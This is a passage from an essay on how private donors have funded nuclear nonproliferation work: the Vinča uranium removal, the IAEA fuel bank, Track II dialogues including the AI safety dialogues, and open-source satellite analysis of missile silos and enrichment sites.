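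That is true, but a donor who sets w to zero here can achieve only part of the field's possible benefit. Suppose the work that only private donors will fund offers a tenth of that benefit and receives all $47 million. The marginal dollar is then worth a tenth of k divided by $47 million, or k divided by $470 million. That is less than the k divided by $312 million that results from counting a tenth of public spending. Setting w to zero gives the higher value only if private-only work makes up more than about 15 percent of the possible benefit.

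Even at a tenth, a nuclear dollar would be worth about three times as much as an AI safety dollar in 2026 if the two fields had the same k. The comparison slightly favors nuclear work because it compares a narrow part of that field with all of AI safety, which also includes advocacy that no government will fund.

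## The case for doing what governments cannot: uranium removal and a fuel bank

Governments don't fund campaigns against their own weapons because they oppose those campaigns. But sometimes a government wants work done and still can't pay for it. Congress may have reserved the money for another purpose, a foreign state may distrust whoever is offering it, or officials may fear setting a precedent. Some donors think private money matters most in these cases, however large the public budget is.

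A formula makes the argument clearer. Suppose a project would do an amount of good V, after allowing for what the state could have done elsewhere with its share of the money. The project lacks one piece, which costs c and which the state can't buy. If p is the chance that the project would fail without a gift, then

value of each dollar given = p × V / c

The formula doesn't include the public budget. If the state pays for nearly everything and the missing part costs little, a gift can do far more good per dollar than another grant in a crowded field. But if officials would have found another way to pay, p is close to zero and the gift mostly spared them the effort of finding the money. NTI has backed two projects that test this argument: the removal of bomb material from a laboratory near Belgrade in 2002, and a reserve of reactor fuel in Kazakhstan.

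### The uranium at Vinča

The Vinča Institute of Nuclear Sciences, outside Belgrade, was Yugoslavia's first nuclear research center. In 1976 it began using Soviet fuel made of highly enriched uranium (HEU), which is at least 20 percent U-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Vinča's fuel was 80 percent U-235. The institute shut down its main reactor in 1984 and kept 48.4 kilograms of unused HEU. Bleek (2003), in *Project Vinca*, reconstructed what happened next from interviews with participants.

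The number of bombs the uranium could have made depended on the design. A crude weapon that fires one piece of uranium into another would have needed nearly all of it, while by one estimate a sophisticated design needs as little as 5.5 kilograms. The US government's public estimate was two and a half bombs. Unused fuel gives off little radiation, so thieves could have handled it safely and detectors could easily have missed it. But the HEU was spread over 5,046 small aluminum slugs weighing more than 800 kilograms in total. A thief would have needed thousands of them, and a chemist to dissolve out the uranium using published methods.

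Security was poor. Visitors noticed no metal or radiation detectors, and in the late 1990s the director let underpaid staff clock in and leave for second jobs. Iraq had already tried to make a bomb from research reactor fuel after invading Kuwait, and the Yugoslav government of Slobodan Milošević had ties to Iraq. But one State Department official told Bleek that people exaggerated the danger for political purposes, though he shared their aim of gathering up the uranium.

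The Clinton administration knew about the uranium by early 1995 and tried to send it back to Russia, but Russia said it had no law allowing it to accept the fuel. Nobody wanted to give Milošević leverage, either. Serbian police arrested him in April 2001, and Debra Cagan, a State Department official, began putting together an offer to the new government.

### Belgrade's price and NTI's $5 million

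Vinča also held about 2.4 tonnes of spent fuel, the radioactive material left over from running a reactor, and Belgrade cared more about that. When Yugoslav scientists described the fuel's condition at a meeting in 1995, an IAEA official thought it "a horror story". Dragan Domazet, the Serbian science minister, would not give up the HEU without help with the spent fuel.

Cagan told NTI that American programs could pay to secure only materials, people and facilities capable of producing a weapon. Most of the spent fuel at Vinča was 2 percent enriched and mainly a hazard to health and the environment. When NTI was considering hiring a company to inspect the site, Cagan had told it to stay away. Not long afterwards, in July 2001, she asked NTI for $5 million and wanted an answer within a week. Ted Turner's first question was why the government couldn't pay. NTI does not generally take on work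 that is "inherently the responsibility of government" (NTI 2002), but it accepted that Washington could not fill this gap.

In February 2002 American negotiators went to Belgrade under orders not to mention NTI's $5 million. They offered $700,000 for the HEU and left two days later with nothing. Within days Laura Holgate, an NTI vice president, and a State Department official met Domazet and reached an agreement in principle. NTI's money was the main thing that had changed between the two meetings, so the timing is good evidence that it mattered.

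Private money also made the negotiations more awkward. The State Department refused to formally link a private gift to the movement of bomb material, so Yugoslavia negotiated roughly parallel agreements with the US government and NTI. NTI had neither the expertise nor the legal protection to run a nuclear clean-up, and the State Department declined to spend NTI's money on its behalf. The IAEA took on the work and added about $2 million of its own. The US government also had to promise a donors' conference before the two sides settled the final terms in July.

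### The convoy and the spent fuel

Vinča's staff packed the HEU in 20 hours in mid-August 2002. Early on 22 August, three convoys, two of them decoys, left the institute on separate routes, protected by 1,200 armed guards, snipers on the rooftops and helicopters overhead. Shortly after eight o'clock, a plane took off with the fuel for Ulyanovsk in Russia. Trucks then took it about 60 miles to a nuclear institute at Dmitrovgrad, which was to dilute it. The State Department contributed nearly $3 million, according to UPI (2002), less than NTI had promised for the clean-up.

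The spent fuel stayed at Vinča for another eight years. By late summer 2003 the IAEA had spent only about $500,000 of the clean-up money, and the donors' conference had not taken place. American officials were telling Belgrade that its spent fuel was not necessarily a priority, because little of it was weapons-usable. In November 2010 a convoy of 16 trucks, protected by about 3,000 security personnel, took 8,030 fuel elements out of Vinča. The fuel reached the Mayak plant in Russia on 22 December.

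According to the Government of Serbia, the whole process cost $55 million, of which Serbia paid 60 percent. NTI's $5 million was about a tenth of what Belgrade needed when it gave up its strongest leverage. The IAEA credits this "seed money" with drawing in the governments that paid for much of the rest. That is plausible for the early years, but Serbia had its own reasons to clean up a site near its capital. The donors also faced a firm deadline, because the job would have lost its place on the Russian shipping schedule after 2010.

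### Whether Washington could have paid

After the operation, some officials who had worked on it doubted that the law had been the obstacle. The State Department's Nonproliferation and Disarmament Fund, which paid for most of the department's share, may spend money despite "any other provision of law". Bleek found that its managers avoided the spent fuel because their budget was small, Congress might object and they did not want Washington to take responsibility for the whole clean-up. One official said the government could "absolutely" have done the job itself, but probably not as fast. In autumn 2002, senior officials told congressional staff that they had all the authority and money they needed, which weakened NTI's case for changing the law.

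So officials probably had the power to pay but would not use it, which makes "could not" too strong. For the uranium in the store, the result was the same as if they had lacked the power. The distinction does matter for p, though, because officials can change their minds faster than Congress can change a law.

The obstacle did not last long. On 26 May 2004 the US energy secretary, Spencer Abraham, announced the Global Threat Reduction Initiative, a program to secure and remove dangerous nuclear and radiological material, with more than $450 million planned. The next day he signed an agreement with Russia that made more than a dozen countries eligible for help in returning fresh and spent fuel, according to NNSA's *United States and Russian Federation Cooperate on Return of Russian-origin Research Reactor* (2004). That would have covered Belgrade's demand. Talks on the agreement had begun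 in 1999, so Vinča did not prompt them, but it gave supporters a good example. Arms Control Association's *Abraham Announces Nuclear Initiative* describes the initiative as an acceleration of existing work.

If the 2004 agreement would have come anyway, NTI's grant may have removed the uranium only about two years early. The gain could be as much as eight years if Belgrade had otherwise kept its HEU until the spent fuel left. If the chance of a theft was 1 percent a year, which is a pure guess, the risk over two years was about 2 percent, and NTI paid about $250 million per theft prevented. Over eight years, that falls to about $65 million. If the chance was only 0.1 percent a year, two years of protection cost $2.5 billion per theft prevented. A nuclear explosion in a city would cost far more than any of these sums, but most thefts would not lead to one. The Vinča removal still looks like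 a good use of $5 million to anyone who took the risk of theft seriously.

### A reserve of reactor fuel

Most nuclear power stations run on low-enriched uranium (LEU) containing less than 5 percent U-235. The plants that enrich it can also make bomb material, so each new one adds to the risk that weapons will spread. A country without its own plant has to buy from a few suppliers, and it may build one because it fears, or claims to fear, that they might cut it off for political reasons. A fuel bank is meant to remove both the motive and the pretext by holding uranium that any state in good standing can buy if its normal supply fails.

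The idea of a fuel bank goes back to President Eisenhower's 1953 "Atoms for Peace" speech, but for half a century no one built one. In March 2005 Nunn telephoned the investor Warren Buffett, an adviser to NTI, according to BuzzFeed News' *The World's First Uranium Bank Is Getting Ready For Withdrawals*. In September 2006 NTI offered the IAEA $50 million with Buffett's backing, on condition that within two years member states contributed another $100 million and the IAEA's board approved the plan.

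A gift like this also gives each government a reason to contribute, since a small pledge may release a much larger sum, and it gives supporters a deadline to cite when they press others to pledge. The International Panel on Fissile Materials' *IAEA approves NTI-supported fuel bank* (2010) lists pledges of $50 million from the United States, €25 million (about $32 million) from the European Union, $10 million each from Kuwait and the United Arab Emirates, and $5 million from Norway. Kuwait's pledge in March 2009 completed the match, about six months late.

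### The votes in Vienna

Approval was harder to get than money. The Non-Proliferation Treaty recognizes its members' right to peaceful nuclear technology, and many developing countries feared that richer ones would use the bank as an excuse to deny them enrichment. Their fear had some basis, because early versions of the plan required recipients to give up enrichment. In June 2009 developing countries on the board stalled the plan, objecting to any measure that might endanger their "inalienable and sovereign right" to make their own fuel, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Enthusiasm for Nuclear Fuel Bank Runs on Empty* (2009).

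NTI extended its deadline three times, each time by a year. Repeated extensions weaken a deadline, but governments couldn't be sure that NTI would grant another. Horner's *Countries Aim for Fuel Bank Endorsement* reports that in September 2010 the US energy secretary, Steven Chu, warned the IAEA's members that the $150 million would be at risk without a decision soon. Supporters also changed the text to say that a country could draw on the bank without giving up any right to enrich.

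On 3 December 2010 the board approved the bank by 28 votes to none, with Argentina, Brazil, Ecuador, South Africa, Tunisia and Venezuela abstaining. A year earlier eight states had voted against a similar Russian proposal. A table of the two votes in Horner's *IAEA Board Approves Fuel Bank Plan* suggests that the plan's supporters had softened the opposition without winning it over. Three of the eight opponents had left the board by the second vote. Four of the other five abstained, and the fifth, Pakistan, was absent. India and Kenya, which had abstained on the Russian plan, voted for NTI's.

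Kazakhstan was the only country to volunteer to host the bank, and it signed an agreement with the IAEA in August 2015. In a message for the occasion, Buffett called himself a patient investor but asked NTI to remind the decision-makers that he was 84. Kazatomprom, the Kazakh state uranium company, and Orano of France supplied the LEU, and the last shipment arrived in December 2019. The bank's 90 tonnes, stored at the Ulba Metallurgical Plant in the east of the country, would fill one ordinary 1,000-megawatt reactor or refuel it three times. The $150 million should also cover about 20 years of operation, according to NucNet.

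### What the bank has changed

No country had asked for any of the uranium by August 2024, the plant told a Kazakh news agency (The Astana Times, *IAEA Low-Enriched Uranium Bank Stores 90 Tons of Nuclear Fuel*, 2024). None appears to have done so since. The IAEA expected requests to be rare, so the lack of them is not in itself a failure. The bank works if a government that would otherwise have built an enrichment plant decides not to.

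It is very hard to find a government that gave up enrichment because of the fuel bank. The United Arab Emirates is the best-known newcomer to nuclear power that has renounced enrichment, but it did so in 2008, before the IAEA board approved the bank. Brazil and Argentina had enrichment programs before the vote, and Iran kept enriching throughout. NTI says only that a safety net will "in theory" let states rely on the international market. A country that quietly dropped its plans because it trusted the bank might never announce it, so the lack of examples does not prove that the bank had no effect. Still, supporters need evidence beyond the logic of the idea, and there is little.

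The bank is also a limited form of insurance. A buyer must have failed to obtain LEU anywhere else, accept IAEA inspections of its nuclear program, have a clean inspection record and pay the full cost of refilling the store. The IAEA's director general decides whether a request meets the criteria. The Carnegie Endowment (2009), a think tank, questioned whether a director general could judge a broken supply contract, since arbitrators may need months or years to do it. Trend, an Azerbaijani news agency, pointed out that a successful buyer would still need a company to turn the uranium into fuel rods. A country that fears a boycott by all the main suppliers would have good reason to doubt that one of them would make the rods.

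Governments could also have paid for the whole bank. No law prevented it, and the $150 million needed is about 6 percent of what NNSA's nonproliferation account receives in a year. Russia stocked its own reserve of 120 tonnes by December 2010, a year after the board approved it, without waiting for a private donor. So other countries had a reserve available before NTI's bank had a site. NTI's $50 million helped create one that belongs to an international body, which matters to a country that does not want to depend on Moscow.

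The credit due to the gift depends on what governments would have done without it. They pledged about $107 million within two and a half years of NTI's offer, for an idea that had been around since 1953, so the offer probably prompted them to act. But fear of Iran's enrichment program was growing at the same time, and Presidents Bush and Obama both supported the bank. If the match caused all the public pledges, each private dollar brought in about two public ones. If governments would have paid for a similar bank a few years later anyway, the gift mainly made it happen sooner, and the IAEA still took nine years after approving the bank to fill it.

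Some of the money is recoverable, which is unusual for a grant, because the uranium still exists. Enriched uranium has become much more expensive since 2019, so the stock is probably worth more than the IAEA paid for it. The site may also have an unplanned use. In May 2026 the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, said that Kazakhstan was willing to take Iran's uranium enriched to 60 percent if Washington and Tehran reached a deal, and he linked the offer to the fuel bank, according to bne IntelliNews' *Will US take up Kazakhstan’s offer to host Iran’s uranium stockpile?*. Storing that near-weapons-grade material would require much tighter security than storing reactor fuel, but it would probably do more for nonproliferation than the bank has done so far.

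### How often such gaps arise

The uranium removal at Vinča is a much better example than the fuel bank of private money doing what a state could not or would not do. The funding gap was small, and the deal followed within days of NTI joining the talks. The fuel bank cost NTI ten times as much, and no country is known to have behaved differently because of it.

But very few removals may need private money as Vinča's did. In August 2002 American officials counted 24 similar sites in 16 countries, according to Dawn's *US to remove uranium from 16 countries* (2002). The next removal was to be in Uzbekistan, and the authorities had not asked NTI to help, RFE/RL (2002) reported. A year later the US government paid to remove 14 kilograms of HEU from Romania. It had also removed almost 600 kilograms from Kazakhstan in 1994 without private donors.

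After 2004 the government began looking for such gaps itself. Its new program had a category called "gap" material, for uranium and plutonium that older programs did not cover. By October 2008 the program had brought back more than 145 kilograms of HEU in that category from Canada, Italy, Belgium and elsewhere, according to NNSA (2008). ExchangeMonitor's *NNSA, EM team up to move spent fuel from Venezuela reactor* (2026) reported that in June 2026 NNSA and its partners finished removing the last HEU from an old research reactor in Venezuela. NNSA's current budget for removing such material is $328 million, more than 60 times NTI's grant for Vinča.

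If a case like Vinča came up once a decade, it would cost donors an average of $500,000 a year, about 1 percent of Toma's $47 million estimate of annual private nuclear funding. A donor who wants to fund such cases therefore needs a modest reserve of uncommitted money and staff whom officials know and trust. Cagan called NTI because it already knew the site and could approve $5 million in days.

NTI now spends much of its effort on other work that a US agency would find difficult. In 2025 it helped persuade the Nevada legislature to pass a unanimous resolution against nuclear testing and held workshops with Chinese experts on preventing accidental launches, according to NTI's *Meeting the Moment* (2026). Chinese experts may speak more freely to former US officials than to current ones.

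## Talks between rival states and open-source intelligence

Private donors pay for much of the unofficial dialogue between rival states and much of the analysis of weapons programs from public data. The talks are useful partly because no participant can commit a government to anything. The analysts also benefit from working outside government, since they can publish findings that an intelligence agency would keep secret.

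### How an unofficial dialogue works

A typical Track II meeting brings together a few dozen former officials, retired officers, scientists and academics for two or three days. If serving officials come in a personal capacity, diplomats often call it Track 1.5. *International AI safety dialogues* (Guest, Aird and Heide, 2023) draws on nuclear precedents to advise organisers of talks on AI. It recommends a neutral place such as Singapore or Switzerland, good translation, and the Chatham House rule, under which participants may use what they hear but not reveal who said it. It also suggests publishing a short summary afterwards, so that each country can see that experts in the other are worried too.

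The ideas then have to reach people in power. Dalia Dassa Kaye, in the Clingendael Institute's *Rethinking Track Two Diplomacy*, divides this process into three steps. Participants first get used to thinking about security with the other side, then adapt what they have heard into something their own country could accept, and finally pass it to officials or the public. The last step depends on personal contacts, so participants in talks on Iran like those the Rockefeller Brothers Fund describes stay in regular touch with policymakers. Founders Pledge's *Theories of Change for Track 2 Diplomacy* advises donors not to fund dialogues without a link to official policymaking.

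The two sides rarely have equal access to their own governments. Guest and colleagues expect Chinese participants to be closer to their government than Americans are to theirs, as Soviet scientists were during the Cold War. Those ties make it easier for ideas to reach China's leaders but limit what Chinese participants can say, so an American who wants to know what Chinese experts privately think may hear something close to the official position.

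Talks can also do harm. Participants may collect intelligence, exaggerate their country's weapons to frighten the other side, or interfere with official negotiators. Founders Pledge suggests keeping governments informed and debriefing participants on which claims to doubt. In talks on AI, researchers may also accidentally reveal how to build more powerful systems, a risk that may make companies reluctant to send their best people.

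Dialogues are cheap by the standards of security policy. NTI spent $3.6 million in 2025 on its nuclear policy program, whose work included workshops with Chinese, Indian and Pakistani experts. Bloomberg reported in 2015 that the Rockefeller Brothers Fund had spent about $4.3 million since 2003 to promote a nuclear agreement with Iran, mostly through a group that held unofficial talks with Iranians. Most of a dialogue's cost is travel, interpreters and staff who spend months persuading the right people to come.

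Governments sometimes fund these talks too. For about fifteen years, until 2019, the Pacific Forum, a Honolulu research institute, used Pentagon money to run nuclear talks with Chinese experts in Beijing. So the speakers' freedom from official instructions matters more than whether the money is private. But a government can stop paying for talks when relations worsen, which is often when they are most needed. NTI accepts no US government money, and other governments supply only 3 percent of its revenue.

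### Pugwash and the test ban

In July 1957, 22 scientists from ten countries met in Pugwash, Nova Scotia, to discuss nuclear weapons. Cyrus Eaton, a Canadian-American industrialist, paid for the meeting. It grew into the Pugwash Conferences, which won the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995. Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* credits the conferences with a part in several treaties, including the 1963 ban on nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water.

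Pugwash contributed an idea to the test ban negotiations that can, unusually, be traced from a conference to a head of government in three months. The negotiations had stalled over underground tests because seismologists could not always distinguish a small explosion from an earthquake. The United States wanted inspectors on Soviet soil, but the Soviet Union regarded inspectors as spies. At a Pugwash conference in London in September 1962, American and Soviet scientists proposed sealed automatic seismic stations, known as black boxes. In December the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered President Kennedy three such stations and two or three inspections a year.

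The two governments could not agree on the number of inspections, so the treaty left out underground tests and the black boxes meant to detect them. Alarm at radioactive fallout and the shock of the Cuban missile crisis are probably enough to explain why Kennedy and Khrushchev agreed to ban the other tests. Pugwash may have improved the atmosphere, but it is hard to say that the treaty depended on it.

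Informal contacts also caused some of the trouble. Khrushchev thought the Americans had signaled that they would accept about three inspections, partly because of a conversation between Jerome Wiesner, Kennedy's science adviser, and the Soviet scientist Yevgeny Fedorov. When American negotiators asked for at least eight, he felt they had misled him. Wiesner was an official, so this wasn't strictly Track II, but a scientist speaking loosely at a private meeting could cause the same kind of misunderstanding.

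Pugwash has a better claim to have influenced the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited defenses against nuclear missiles. American scientists argued that such defenses would lead the other side to build more warheads and would give an advantage to whoever fired first. In *Unarmed Forces* (1999), the political scientist Matthew Evangelista traced how they won over Soviet colleagues. The head of the Soviet Pugwash delegation was skeptical in January 1964 but became more sympathetic later that year, after several informal meetings with Americans. He and his colleagues could take the argument to the Soviet leadership.

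Even in this case, the evidence has gaps. The talks spread an argument that Americans had already developed, and some Soviet experts reached the same view on their own or by reading American journals. Soviet leaders also had another reason to sign, because their missile defense around Moscow was expensive and unlikely to stop a large attack. But when Pugwash began, American and Soviet scientists had almost no other way to discuss nuclear strategy, so it is reasonable to think that the conferences at least sped up the change of mind.

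### Seismometers in Kazakhstan

In May 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, signed an agreement with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to put American seismometers near the main Soviet nuclear test site in Kazakhstan and matching ones near the American site in Nevada. The Soviet Union had paused its nuclear tests, but the Reagan administration had refused to join the pause, partly on the grounds that nobody could verify a ban. Private donors funded the project, and American seismologists had the first station running in July.

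The same underground explosion produces a stronger distant seismic signal in Kazakhstan's hard old rock than in Nevada's. Analysts who ignored this difference would overestimate the size of Soviet tests, and the US administration was then accusing Moscow of exceeding a 150-kiloton limit. Measurements near the Soviet test site helped determine how large the correction should be. They also showed that the rock carried high-frequency waves well, which made small explosions easier to detect.

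The stations were seriously limited because the Soviet side insisted on turning them off during its own tests, which resumed in February 1987. Still, after resisting foreign monitoring for decades, the Soviet Union now had American scientists living near its test site. In August and September 1988 each government measured one test at the other's site, and in 1990 they brought into force the treaty containing the 150-kiloton limit, with new rules on monitoring.

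NRDC could do this because it was not the US government, which would have undercut its own position by helping. The Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, was also looking for ways to show that he was serious about a test ban, and he might have found another. The project's main contribution was probably evidence that Moscow would allow monitoring on its territory, at least when it wasn't testing. Before 1986, Americans could only argue about whether it would.

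### American and Chinese nuclear experts

The Pacific Forum's talks lapsed in 2019 and restarted in Shanghai in March 2024. Reuters reported that the Chinese participants, who included retired officers, told the Americans that China would not threaten to use nuclear weapons over Taiwan because it was sure it could win without them. None of the participants could speak for Beijing, but the remark was useful to American planners who worry about what China would do if it were losing. A Chinese official would have found it harder to discuss that question.

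The American and Chinese governments held arms control talks in Washington in November 2023, but China suspended them in July 2024 in protest at American arms sales to Taiwan. Unofficial contacts continued. In October 2025 the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) held its second workshop in Beijing on "fail-safe" reviews, in which a nuclear state checks its safeguards against accidental or unauthorized launches. The American delegation, which included NTI's co-founder Sam Nunn, also met senior officials of the foreign ministry and the Communist Party. A further dialogue with the Shanghai Institutes for International Studies, on nuclear risks and technologies such as AI, was to hold its first workshops in 2026.

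NTI says its progress was "reflected in" a November 2025 Chinese government paper on arms control, which mentions preventing accidental or unauthorized launches. The paper appeared a month after the workshop, but governments take longer than that to draft such papers. China had also agreed to similar words in January 2022, when it and the other four nuclear powers recognized by the Non-Proliferation Treaty promised to strengthen measures against unauthorized or unintended use. NTI would have a stronger case if China carried out a review, as the United States did between 2022 and 2024 after NTI urged it to.

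Biosecurity has a similar channel. In 2025 NTI took American experts to China for the first in-person meeting with the China Arms Control and Disarmament Association since 2018. The two groups then issued a joint statement, signed by the association's secretary-general and an NTI vice president, asking governments to require DNA synthesis screening and set rules for research related to mirror life. Both groups also committed to training younger specialists through exchanges and workshops (NTI, 2026). The statement gives officials in each country some evidence that a mandatory screening rule would have supporters in the other.

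### Scientists and officials on AI

The best-known unofficial talks on AI are the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). Four computer scientists started them in 2023: Yoshua Bengio from Canada, Stuart Russell from Berkeley, and Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang from Tsinghua University in Beijing. Tsinghua's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) lists five meetings.

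| Meeting | Main subject of the statement |
|---|---|
| Oxford, October 2023 | Coordinated international action on AI risks |
| Beijing, March 2024 | "Red lines", such as systems that copy themselves or deceive regulators |
| Venice, September 2024 | Emergency plans, proof of safety before release, ways to verify claims |
| Shanghai, July 2025 | Deception by AI systems and keeping them under human control |
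| London, 2026 | Cyberattacks and biological attacks that use AI |

The Safe AI Forum organises the talks. It began as a project of the research group FAR.AI and became independent in 2025, according to *Safe AI Forum Spins Out From FAR.AI* (2025). Heide, who co-wrote the advice to organisers, now runs it. Good Ventures, Tuna and Moskovitz's foundation, lists two grants to the forum totaling $1,167,513, and the Packard Foundation's *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute* lists $300,000 for 2025 and $150,000 for 2026. These grants total about $1.6 million, or one percent of Coefficient Giving's single grant to Resolution. Other donors and local partners have presumably covered some of the costs. The Berggruen Institute co-hosted the Venice meeting, and the IDAIS website lists the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute as a partner the next year.

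The statements have become more specific. In Venice, according to *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024), the participants asked states to require a strong safety case from developers, with independent audits, before the release of any model above a certain level of capability. They presented the text to policy experts and former heads of state during the last part of the program. In London they predicted that people with little technical skill would gain some state-level cyberattack abilities within a year, and asked states to work together to prevent this.

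Other talks take place outside IDAIS. *China–Europe Track II Dialogue on the Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS), describes four meetings that CISS held in 2024 and 2025 with the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue, a mediation group in Geneva. Singapore's government also offers a place to meet. The participants named in Singapore AISI's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) include people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and a Chinese state research academy.

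Scientists also meet without diplomatic help. American and Chinese researchers write more papers together than researchers from any other two countries, including on AI safety, according to *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025). That makes AI very different from nuclear physics in 1957, and a dialogue that only introduced researchers to each other would add little. IDAIS mainly adds joint statements and its senior members' access to officials.

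Official talks have been much less regular. American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI, and that November Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. The official talks then stopped, and the two governments did not agree to restart them until a summit in Beijing in May 2026, according to *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026). Between the Geneva meeting and the Beijing summit, IDAIS met twice, once in China. Founders Pledge expects Track II to keep a channel open through a change of president, among other benefits.

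In September 2026 the US treasury secretary and a Chinese vice premier discussed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that threaten national security. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) lists mutual mistrust, competition and American accusations of AI theft as obstacles. Days later the two presidents announced a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The White House called it a "Super Intelligence" dialogue, using President Trump's preferred term, while Beijing called it an "AI" dialogue (ChinaTechNews, 2026, *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*).

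The incident channel resembles the incident reporting that IDAIS participants had proposed in Venice two years earlier as part of an international agreement. But officials could easily have taken the idea from nuclear diplomacy, where rivals have long reported accidents to each other. Both governments also had more immediate reasons to want a channel, since AI models had become much better at hacking. The scientists arguably helped make the subject respectable, but nobody has shown that the channel would not exist without them.

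### Why it is hard to show that talks change policy

The strongest evidence of influence in AI is the China AI Safety and Development Association, which China set up in 2025 as its counterpart to the Western AI safety institutes. The Carnegie Endowment traces the body to a small group of Chinese scientists who began to worry about AI safety in the late 2010s and then took part in international forums and statements. The same people met foreign experts and built the institution, so there is an identifiable path from the meetings to the institution. However, they were already concerned before the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) existed, and they had domestic reasons for wanting such a body.

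Much of the other testimony comes from interested parties. Zhang said in 2024 that many governments, including China's, had used IDAIS statements to form their policies, but he is one of the founders and did not name any of these policies. The magazine Noema, which compares IDAIS with Pugwash, is published by the institute that co-hosted the Venice meeting. Organisers often can't supply better evidence, because they promised participants confidentiality and officials seldom say where they got an idea.

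Comparing countries that hold talks with countries that don't would not show whether talks lead to agreements. Rivals are more likely to let their experts meet when relations are already improving, so better relations may explain both the talks and the agreements. Donors can also set up talks because a conflict is getting worse, which makes the talks look useless. *Bridging Divides* (Allen, Badr and colleagues, 2013) placed unofficial talks on Syria, Bahrain and Lebanon under the heading of limited influence, but those were among the hardest conflicts in the region.

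ORS Impact's *Nuclear Challenges* (2020), the study that came before MacArthur's exit, drew on more than a year of data collection but could not connect the dialogues to the foundation's goal. Kaye's *Talking to the Enemy* examines dialogues in the Middle East and South Asia and considers separately whether they changed the participants, public debate or official policy. A dialogue can easily change its participants without changing official policy.

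A donor therefore has to judge a dialogue mostly by who attends and whom they talk to afterwards. A series costs around a million dollars a year, so it does not need to succeed often. Ten series run for twenty years would cost $200 million, less than one percent of NNSA's 2026 budget, and a single treaty as significant as the 1972 one might justify all of it. But donors could use the same reasoning to excuse any number of useless conferences, so they need to be willing to close a series whose participants have lost their access.

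### Finding missile silos from space

Open-source intelligence has a clearer record, because other people can check the analysts' findings. In June 2021 the *Washington Post* reported that China was building 119 nearly identical structures in the desert near Yumen, in Gansu province. Decker Eveleth, a young researcher, had found them in commercial satellite images while working with Jeffrey Lewis's team at the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, part of the Middlebury Institute in California.

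Eveleth began with a few silos that analysts had already watched China build at a training area near Jilantai, in Inner Mongolia, where crews put large inflatable domes over the holes while they worked. He looked for the same domes elsewhere in images from the company Planet, whose satellites photograph nearly all the world's land every day. These images show objects a few meters across, which is enough to pick out a dome but not to see what it is for.

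The layout was further evidence that the sites were missile silos. They lay about three kilometers apart in a rough grid, far enough to stop one warhead from destroying two silos. Sharper images showed excavations, new roads, trenches that could hold cables, and what might be underground launch centers. Older images showed when work had started. Chinese commentators suggested that the structures were a wind farm. The region has many wind turbines, but builders do not usually pour turbine foundations under inflatable domes or connect them to bunkers.

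Other analysts could now look for the same features. In July, Matt Korda and Hans Kristensen of the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), a research group in Washington, found a second field, near Hami in Xinjiang, with space for about 110 silos. Builders had put up only 14 domes and cleared ground for another 19, so Korda and Kristensen reached the 110 figure by extending the grid. In August a researcher at a US Air Force institute identified a third field in Inner Mongolia. The Pentagon confirmed all three in its annual report on China that November. FAS later put the total at about 320 silos.

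Images couldn't show how many missiles China would put in the silos. Lewis suggested that it might move a small number of missiles among many silos, so that an attacker would have to target every one. In that case, counting 320 silos as 320 missiles would greatly exaggerate the threat. In late 2025 the Pentagon judged that China had loaded more than 100 silos, but outsiders couldn't check that figure from images of closed lids.

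### Enrichment sites and the limits of a photograph

A uranium enrichment plant is harder to identify from above than a silo because it may look like any large factory. In August 2002 an Iranian exile group announced that Iran was building a secret nuclear site at Natanz and described it as a plant for making fuel. The Institute for Science and International Security, a small Washington group led by the physicist David Albright, obtained commercial satellite images of the site. The images showed two huge halls that the builders intended to bury and smaller buildings that suited a pilot plant. Albright and his colleague Corey Hinderstein concluded that Iran was building centrifuges to enrich uranium, and they made the images public in December. IAEA inspectors visited in February 2003 and found centrifuges.

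The exiles' tip was essential, since nobody had searched all of Iran for large excavations. The analysts located the site exactly and corrected the claim about its purpose. They also made it embarrassing for the IAEA and Iran to stay silent.

Doubts about a suspected nuclear site can last for years. In 2018 Middlebury's analysts and the writer Ankit Panda identified a building at Kangson, near Pyongyang in North Korea, as an enrichment plant, partly because snow melted from its roof in winter, which suggested that it was heated. In 2020 Olli Heinonen, a former head of IAEA inspections, argued that the building was more probably used to make centrifuge parts. Both readings were reasonable given the evidence available from outside. The IAEA later treated Kangson as an enrichment site, after North Korea had released photographs of its leader walking among centrifuges.

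Some open-source errors have been much worse. In 2011 a Georgetown University team led by Phillip Karber, a former Pentagon official, studied China's military tunnels and suggested that the country might have as many as 3,000 nuclear warheads, when most estimates were in the low hundreds. Gregory Kulacki of the Union of Concerned Scientists traced the Chinese sources for the high numbers to an anonymous internet post from the 1990s. Public data includes a lot of rumor, and photographs of tunnels do not show what is inside them.

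### Who pays, and who sells the pictures

Foundations pay for much of this work. FAS has credited the Ploughshares Fund, Longview Philanthropy and the New-Land Foundation, among others, for supporting its regular estimates of world nuclear arsenals, which newspapers and governments often quote. The Middlebury center and Albright's institute have received both foundation grants and government money. Persbo's Open Nuclear Network, which uses public data to study the Korean peninsula, belongs to PAX sapiens, a member of the Carnegie consortium.

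Government funding does not necessarily corrupt analysts, but it matters most when the government dislikes their conclusions. In September 2002 the Bush administration said that Iraq had sought aluminum tubes for centrifuges. Albright's institute publicly questioned this, citing experts who thought the tubes were unsuitable. He was right, but the war went ahead. An analyst whose salary depended on the administration would have found it harder to speak up.

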